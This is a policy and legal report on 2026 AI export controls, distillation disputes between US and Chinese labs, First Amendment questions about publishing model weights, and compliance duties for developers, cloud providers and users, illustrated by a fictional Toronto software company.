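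A rule for hosts would affect people who lack the money or skill to run K3.1 Pro themselves, probably including most casual misusers. It would not affect a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, and a host in another country could ignore it. If the rule banned Chinese models instead of requiring hosts to prevent misuse, it would mainly affect lawful customers. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work, according to Fortune.

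### What US developers reported about distillation

A model's owner chooses whether to publish its weights, but others can distil the model against the owner's wishes. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

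The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the accounts collected 32 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Answers from another company's model therefore cannot replace the main part of training. They are most useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code or use tools, and a relatively small number of good examples can make a large difference.

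The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. A year earlier, Kratsios had opposed restrictions on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The two positions are compatible because the accusation concerned how Moonshot had built the model, not its release.

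China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), in CSET's translation, calls the accusations baseless and a double standard. Outsiders can partly check two of the ministry's arguments.

The first argument is that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones to be copies. Fable 5 was open to the public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access before it released K3. That is very little time for Fable to have shaped the whole model. Moonshot could still have done some late training on Fable's answers, and it could have used earlier Claude models for longer. The White House charge would be easier to judge if officials published the dates and the number of exchanges involved.

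The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. In at least one case, reported by Fortune, the American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Both sides use the same general method, so the dispute is mainly about permission. K2.5's weights were public, whereas Anthropic accused companies of lying to open accounts.

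### Distillation under export law

A licence system is poorly suited to distillation. An exporter normally sends a particular item to a particular buyer, and officials can compare the item with a list. In distillation, the buyer receives millions of answers, nearly all harmless if read alone, and what matters is the ability they convey together. According to a Just Security article on model outputs, export rules assume separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. It is also unsettled whether an answer sent abroad is an export at all, the question Harvard Law Review raised about the June order.

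Washington has therefore looked at tools aimed at the accused companies:

- **Investigation.** BIS is formally investigating whether Chinese developers such as Moonshot have had access to advanced American chips, according to Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. This concerns the older hardware controls and does not depend on proving distillation.
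- **The Entity List.** Officials discussed adding Moonshot, though one described the talks as preliminary. A listing would make it harder for the company to obtain American chips and software. It would not stop Americans from downloading Moonshot's weights, because the Entity List restricts exports to a company, not imports from it.
- **Liability for hosts.** The administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, an article in Lawfare says.
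- **Sanctions.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said these were "on the table". Full blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot. Large American hosts could then not make the separate agreement that K3's licence requires, while a small company could still have the files and need no contract beyond the public licence.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but says the campaign went too far if it meant that open models should have no duty to reduce risks. None of the proposed restrictions had stopped an American site from hosting K3.1 Pro's weights when Moonshot published them in November.

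Sanctions and liability would punish distillation after it has happened. They might deter a company that wants American customers or investors, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned. Developers are better placed to detect false accounts early, and they can share warnings with one another without waiting for a new export rule.

### Encryption and the First Amendment

Any US licence requirement for publishing weights would raise a constitutional question under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires official permission to publish. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the United States controlled encryption software as a munition.

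Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the following year that source code is speech. The government then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and the judge found the new rules unconstitutional too. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion without adequate deadlines or court review.

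The decision is a weaker precedent than it appears because the appeals court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a court eventually dismissed the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

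**Are weights speech?** Unlike Snuffle, weights are not written by hand, and a researcher cannot read them as an explanation of an idea. They resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the *Bernstein* panel stressed that it was not holding all software to be expressive. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise them, and developers make many deliberate choices about how a model writes and what it refuses. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open.

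Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban was aimed at the program's function. The same reasoning could support a rule aimed at a model's ability to write cyberattacks, but not one aimed at the political opinions in its answers.

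Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, probably has no First Amendment rights, but American readers do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The case involved a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. An American researcher could cite the case against a ban on downloading Chinese weights, although the government would answer that weights, unlike a magazine, can be used to break into computers.

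**Safeguards for a licensing system.** Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts require them. The standard model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. That decision requires a censor to act within a short, fixed time. To stop publication, the government must go to court and prove its case, and the court must decide promptly.

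Current export law does not work this way. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, and in June 2026 Anthropic received an order with no published criteria and no end date. For weights, Congress could set a public threshold, give officials perhaps 30 days to test a model, and let publication go ahead unless a judge agreed to stop it. Officials may object that a judge has little time to assess a technical risk and that a mistaken release cannot be undone. The *Freedman* rules partly address this concern by allowing a brief delay while the court decides.

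A court would also consider whether stopping one publication would achieve anything. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper in Wisconsin printed similar information. If a comparable model from DeepSeek or Moonshot was already available to download, a developer told to withhold its weights could argue that the order would achieve nothing.

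## What the rules ask of developers, cloud providers and users

The table shows the trade and technology duties in force in December 2026. US rules apply to American chips wherever they are, so a data-centre operator in Frankfurt or Singapore that uses them has to follow the rules in the US column as well as its own country's law.

| Who must act | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
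| Developer | No general licence requirement for closed weights or API access. Must keep its technology from barred users and uses, and may need a licence to show controlled know-how or source code to foreign staff. | Must register before transferring or licensing a technology on the October draft list abroad, and needs a licence for technologies already in the catalogue. No registration for ordinary API sales. | No licence for weights as such. Must notify the national authority if it knows an unlisted model is meant for certain military or repressive uses. |
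| Cloud or data-centre operator | Needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre to customers owned in China or another arms-embargoed country. In five countries, new advanced chips need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned. | None for renting out computing power. Must register before transferring listed cluster technology abroad. | None for renting out computing power. Needs a licence to send listed chips out of the EU. |
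| Business user | None for ordinary use of a model through an API. | None for using an API or running a published model. | None for ordinary use. |

A fictional software company in Toronto has 80 employees, including citizens of Canada, India, China and the United States. It has annual revenue of $12 million from a program that summarises insurance claims. The program sends most claims to a Claude model through Anthropic's API. For Asian customers, the company runs its own smaller models on 200 Nvidia H100s that it rents from a Singaporean data centre. It is also considering a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. The rules in the table place almost no duties on the company, but they place many on the suppliers it depends on.

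### Developers: staff, users and weights

An American developer has to know which employees are foreign nationals and what each of them can see. In practice, it records each person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, classifies its code and technical documents, and restricts access to any material it would need a licence to show a particular employee. These checks can also expose the developer to discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against some non-citizen workers.

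The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have led to much wider checks. Mayer Brown says that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could trigger licence obligations even if they work outside the United States. The government lifted the order without settling whether that reading was right.

Checking users is much harder. Anthropic says its models have hundreds of millions of users. A network address or payment card suggests where a person is, but not their nationality. Passports would show nationality, but checking 200 million of them would cost $200 million at an assumed $1 each. A foreign passport also doesn't show whether its holder is a US permanent resident, whom export law treats much like a citizen.

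When the customer is a business, the developer usually sees one account but not the people who use it. The Toronto company's program sends claims to Claude automatically, and any of the company's 80 employees may read the results. If Anthropic had to exclude people of certain nationalities, it would have to rely on the company to report who has access.

No US rule currently stops the company's Indian and Chinese employees from using Claude in Toronto. The main uncertainty is whether the Commerce Department will send Anthropic or another developer a new letter. The company can prepare by listing which employees use which tools. It should take advice before cutting off employees of particular nationalities, because Ontario's Human Rights Code restricts discrimination at work on grounds that include citizenship and place of origin.

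**Weights.** An American developer mainly has to check that neither the recipient of its weights nor their intended use is forbidden. It still needs an inventory of every copy, including those at cloud partners, because the government could impose a new requirement within hours. A Chinese developer needs the same inventory to decide which transfers to register. The Toronto company never receives Claude's weights, so none of this applies to it directly.

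### Owners that a developer refuses to serve

Developers sometimes restrict access more than the law requires. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

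The Toronto company belongs to its Canadian founders, so it passes this test. But suppose it raises money and ends up with three groups of owners. The founders keep 45 percent, a Singaporean fund holds 40 percent and a Beijing company holds 15 percent. A Shenzhen company owns 60 percent of the Singaporean fund. The size of the Chinese stake depends on the method of counting:

- Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives 0.6 × 40 + 15 = 39 percent.
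- Treating the fund as wholly Chinese, because a Chinese company owns most of it, gives 40 + 15 = 55 percent.

US sanctions law uses the second method for companies owned by people on its blocking list. Anthropic's announcement did not specify a method, so the Toronto company should get a written answer before it takes the money. Otherwise, it could lose access to its main model because of an investment that no government had forbidden.

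The US rule on remote access to chips depends instead on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. After the same funding round, the company would still be headquartered in Toronto and have no majority shareholder, so it would probably not count as Chinese-owned under this rule. An agreement that let the two Chinese-linked investors vote together would make that much less certain.

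### Early access for governments

US developers that join the voluntary framework on early government access set up secure access, explain their safeguards and assign engineers to fix the problems testers find. A large developer can do this while it finishes other products, but a month spent on this work may delay most of the income of a small developer with a single model.

The Toronto company takes no part in this testing, but may have to wait longer for new models because of it. When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, everyone else had to wait. If such releases become normal, an American competitor on the partner list could use a new model several weeks before the Toronto company. The government has not published rules for how a foreign company could be selected.

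### Cloud providers: finding the ultimate parent

Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November 2026 rule will require all data centres in Singapore to look for shell companies and subsidiaries controlled from China and other embargoed places.

A careful provider starts with the customer's entry in the company register, follows each controlling shareholder upwards until it reaches a company that nobody else controls, and then checks where that company has its headquarters. The place of incorporation can be misleading. ByteDance's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing. The provider should also check who pays the bills, who guarantees the contract and who can appoint directors. If the customer is a reseller, the provider should run the same checks on the reseller's customers.

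Public records often don't show who controls a company. Singapore, for example, keeps a central register of the people who control companies, but it is not open to the public. A provider there therefore has to ask the customer for documents and a signed statement, and check them against any other sources it can find.

The licence requirement, as worded, does not seem to cover a Singaporean company that has no parent company and is owned by a Chinese citizen. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects providers to check for ownership or control by "persons" in embargoed countries, not only companies. The provider should therefore find out whether the owner is acting for a business in China.

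The Toronto company is an easy case under its current ownership. It gives its Singaporean provider a shareholder list and a signed statement, and promises to report any change.

### Measuring, separating and recording

The provider has to add up the chips it makes available to Chinese-owned customers, using the TPP of each model. If these customers rent 300 H100s and 200 B200s, the total is:

300 × 15,800 + 200 × 36,000 = 11.94 million TPP.

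One more server with eight H100s would bring it to about 12.07 million, just above the limit. These TPP figures are approximate, and a provider this close to the limit would need exact ones.

Shared systems are harder to measure. A customer that uses 1,000 H100s for 12 hours a day has 15.8 million TPP while its jobs are running, but averages only 7.9 million over the day. Because TPP measures speed, the cautious method is to count the most a customer can use at any moment. The provider can then set a firm limit in the software that assigns chips to jobs. A cap of 680 H100s would leave a margin of about a tenth.

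The Toronto company's 200 chips come to 3.16 million TPP, none of which counts as long as the company and its customers have no Chinese owners. Now suppose it reserves 50 of them for the Singapore branch of an insurer based in Shenzhen. If the data centre already rents 720 H100s to other Chinese-owned customers, its total becomes:

(720 + 50) × 15,800 ≈ 12.17 million TPP.

On a cautious reading, which adds unrelated customers together, the Toronto company has triggered a licence requirement for the data centre without renting any extra chips. It is also unclear whether the insurer has "access" to computing power, since it only receives summaries from a program. It is easier to argue that the insurer has access if chips are reserved for it than if everyone's claims run on shared machines. The company should tell the data centre about the insurer before signing the contract.

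Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. The separation would have to be technical, since it would not be enough to describe linked machines as separate in a contract. The drawback is that the provider could not use idle chips at one site to cover a failure or a busy day at the other. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for industry comments on the rule.

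US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. A cloud provider should save the customer's ownership documents, the questions it asked, the date of each check, the number and type of chips rented, and every later change. Liability depends partly on what the provider knew at the time, so a dated record of a reasonable inquiry is its best defence if a customer lied.

### New chips in Singapore

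The Toronto company can keep renting its 200 H100s, but it may have trouble getting more if its provider is Singaporean-owned and has to wait for a US licence.

Debets (2026) writes in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* that shipments are stalling while companies work out what information they need. Buyers have to disclose what will happen to the products and who will use their computing power, but they may not know this themselves. Nvidia and other suppliers have reportedly paused or reduced shipments to Singapore, although the government says these reports are unconfirmed.

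Singapore is trying to keep its access to American AI chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore can help the United States check how AI chips are used in the country (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments have agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). But Wong has said, "We do not enforce America's export controls." A Singaporean provider therefore needs to satisfy BIS directly, and approval from its own government may not be enough.

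The Toronto company can avoid the delay by moving to an exempt American-owned data centre in Singapore or by renting in Canada, which is not one of the five countries. Moving to Canada would make the service slower for Asian customers, and some of them may not want their claims data to leave Singapore.

### Users: losing a model without warning

Anthropic had until about seven on a Friday evening, Toronto time, to comply with the June order. If the Toronto company had just switched its program to Fable 5 and nobody had noticed the failure until nine on Monday morning, the program would have been down for about 62 hours. A common promise of 99.9 percent availability allows only 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

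The company could have restored its service quickly if it had known everywhere its software used Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some systems adopt the newest model automatically, and that a model may be hidden inside a sales platform, coding tool or autonomous agent. The law firm advises customers to check model names and fallback settings, to ask vendors whether they might still send requests to a suspended model, and to record when access stopped and what replaced the model.

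The order reached as far as it did because of foreign staff. Sorting employees by nationality would not have helped the Toronto company, because nearly all of them were foreign nationals under US law and Anthropic had turned the model off for everyone. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, not to its customers, but a customer that knowingly helped to get around it could still have been liable under the general US export rules. It is less clear what a customer would have to do if a developer restored access for Americans only.

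**Contracts.** Most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). So the Toronto company would probably get no compensation from Anthropic and still owe refunds to its customers. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit did not settle this because it was against the government, not Anthropic.

The company can ask Anthropic to refund prepaid fees after a suspension and to give notice where the law allows it, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get either. The company has more control over its own sales contracts, which can allow it to change models and exclude downtime caused by government orders from its availability promise.

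Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. An insurer may have forbidden the Toronto company to let anyone keep its claims that long. The company would need to check the data terms of every replacement too, and would have little time to do so during an outage.

### Choosing and testing a substitute

A substitute is useful only if it does not fail for the same reason as the original:

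| Substitute | Would it have worked in June 2026? | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An older Claude model | Yes | A wider order against Anthropic |
| Another US developer's model | Yes | A US rule covering all frontier models |
| A Canadian model on the company's own servers | Yes | Weaker performance, supply of US chips |
| A Chinese open-weight model | Yes | US sanctions or rules for hosts, customers' objections |

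The company should run each candidate on its own past claims. A hundred are too few, because if the main model gets 96 right and the substitute 93, chance could easily explain the difference. Several hundred would give a better comparison, especially if they included rare and difficult cases. The company should also send a small share of real claims to the substitute every week, because a connection that nobody uses tends to break unnoticed.

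Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one Chinese candidate. Because US export rules exempt most published models, the Toronto company could probably download and run the weights without a licence. Any duty to register in China would fall on Moonshot, as the exporter, and EU trade law adds no duty for running the model in Toronto. If Moonshot's commercial terms match those for the earlier Kimi K3, they would probably not affect a company of this size.

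Future US action is the main uncertainty. If sanctions on Moonshot led American cloud companies to stop hosting its models, the Toronto company could run a saved copy on a Canadian provider's chips.

Running the model privately is expensive. At an assumed $48 an hour for two eight-chip servers, 18 days would cost:

$48 × 24 × 18 = $20,736.

Keeping them ready all year would cost about $420,000, or 3.5 percent of the company's revenue. Saving the weights and keeping a pay-as-you-go account with a provider that already hosts the model would cost much less. The saved copy protects the company if the model disappears, but not if chips are scarce on the day it needs them.

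### What customers lost in June

Public evidence of losses during the 18 days is mostly individual accounts. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the best-documented case. Legion, which makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, told the court that the shutdown had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm because it could not win back the ground it was losing to competitors.

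Legion had a reason to describe the harm in strong terms, because a court weighs irreparable harm when deciding whether to suspend an order. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models were still available, so it is more plausible that Legion lost development time than that its business stopped working. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage.

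The order also disrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web. The European Commission had also recently gained access, and said after the order that the models offered significant benefits for cyber defence, The Irish Times reported.

The clearest commercial response was at Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells models customers can run on their own systems. It reported a surge of inquiries, including many from governments worried about losing access to the technology, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. The inquiries were not signed contracts, and Cohere had an obvious interest in publicising them, but they suggest that some customers now value control over a model enough to consider a less capable one.

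### Governments and domestic models

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that Europeans had always known about their dependence on American technology "but never really felt" it. "Sovereign AI" usually means models and computing power that a country can control itself. French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal in practice. The Logic's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives* reports that Canadian policymakers treated the order as proof that Canada needed its own capabilities.

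Much of the public money was already committed by then:

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI Unit, £500 million | April 2026 | Announced before the order |
| UK AI Hardware Plan, £1.1 billion | Early June 2026 | Announced before the order |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June 2026 | Announced before the order |
| Indian support for 12 AI projects | Reported 16 June 2026 | Announced after the order |
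| Indian fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year | June 2026 | Proposal |
| European fund of €100 billion | June 2026 | Proposal |

TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* is the source for the British figures and the European fund, an idea of Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. Canada's government had already promised in its AI strategy to work with like-minded countries so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools.

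India's 12 projects include the university-led BharatGen consortium and the start-up Sarvam AI, according to Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026). The report appeared only four days after the order, so planning for the projects probably began earlier. The order had a clearer effect on the debate. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes the proposed annual fund and calls for India to use more open-source and Chinese models.

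Surveys show demand for local services, but not how much customers will pay for them. The British cloud company Civo, which sells such services, found that 72 percent of UK IT leaders thought innovation in the country required domestic infrastructure. Only 43 percent said they required their AI work to run under UK law.

Domestic projects still leave countries dependent on the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts more than 130 national sovereign AI initiatives, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Of these, 59 percent are infrastructure projects, and Nvidia supplies the chips for about half of those. A country that trains its own model on Nvidia chips is safer from an order like the one in June, but it still needs American permission or goodwill to expand.

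### Who pays

Compliance has a large fixed cost. If the Toronto company spent $300,000 a year on a lawyer, ownership checks and a tested backup, that would be 2.5 percent of its revenue. A cloud company with $100 billion in revenue could spend a hundred times as much, and that would be only 0.03 percent of its revenue. Large companies can also negotiate better contracts and run their own servers in several countries.

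The November 2026 chip rule adds to this advantage by creating what Garekar calls a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore. A local provider will probably pass some of its licensing costs on to customers such as the Toronto company, which can compare the provider's price with that of an exempt American competitor.

Debets sees an opportunity for Singaporean companies that improve their checks early, because they can become trusted traders while others are still looking for documents. This is realistic for a well-funded data-centre operator, but a small reseller has less to gain because it may spend money on a licence application and still be refused.

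Anthropic's size did not protect it from the June order, but did help it respond. The company could send a technical team to Washington over the weekend and train a new classifier within weeks. A developer with one product and a few months' cash might not have survived the same 18 days.
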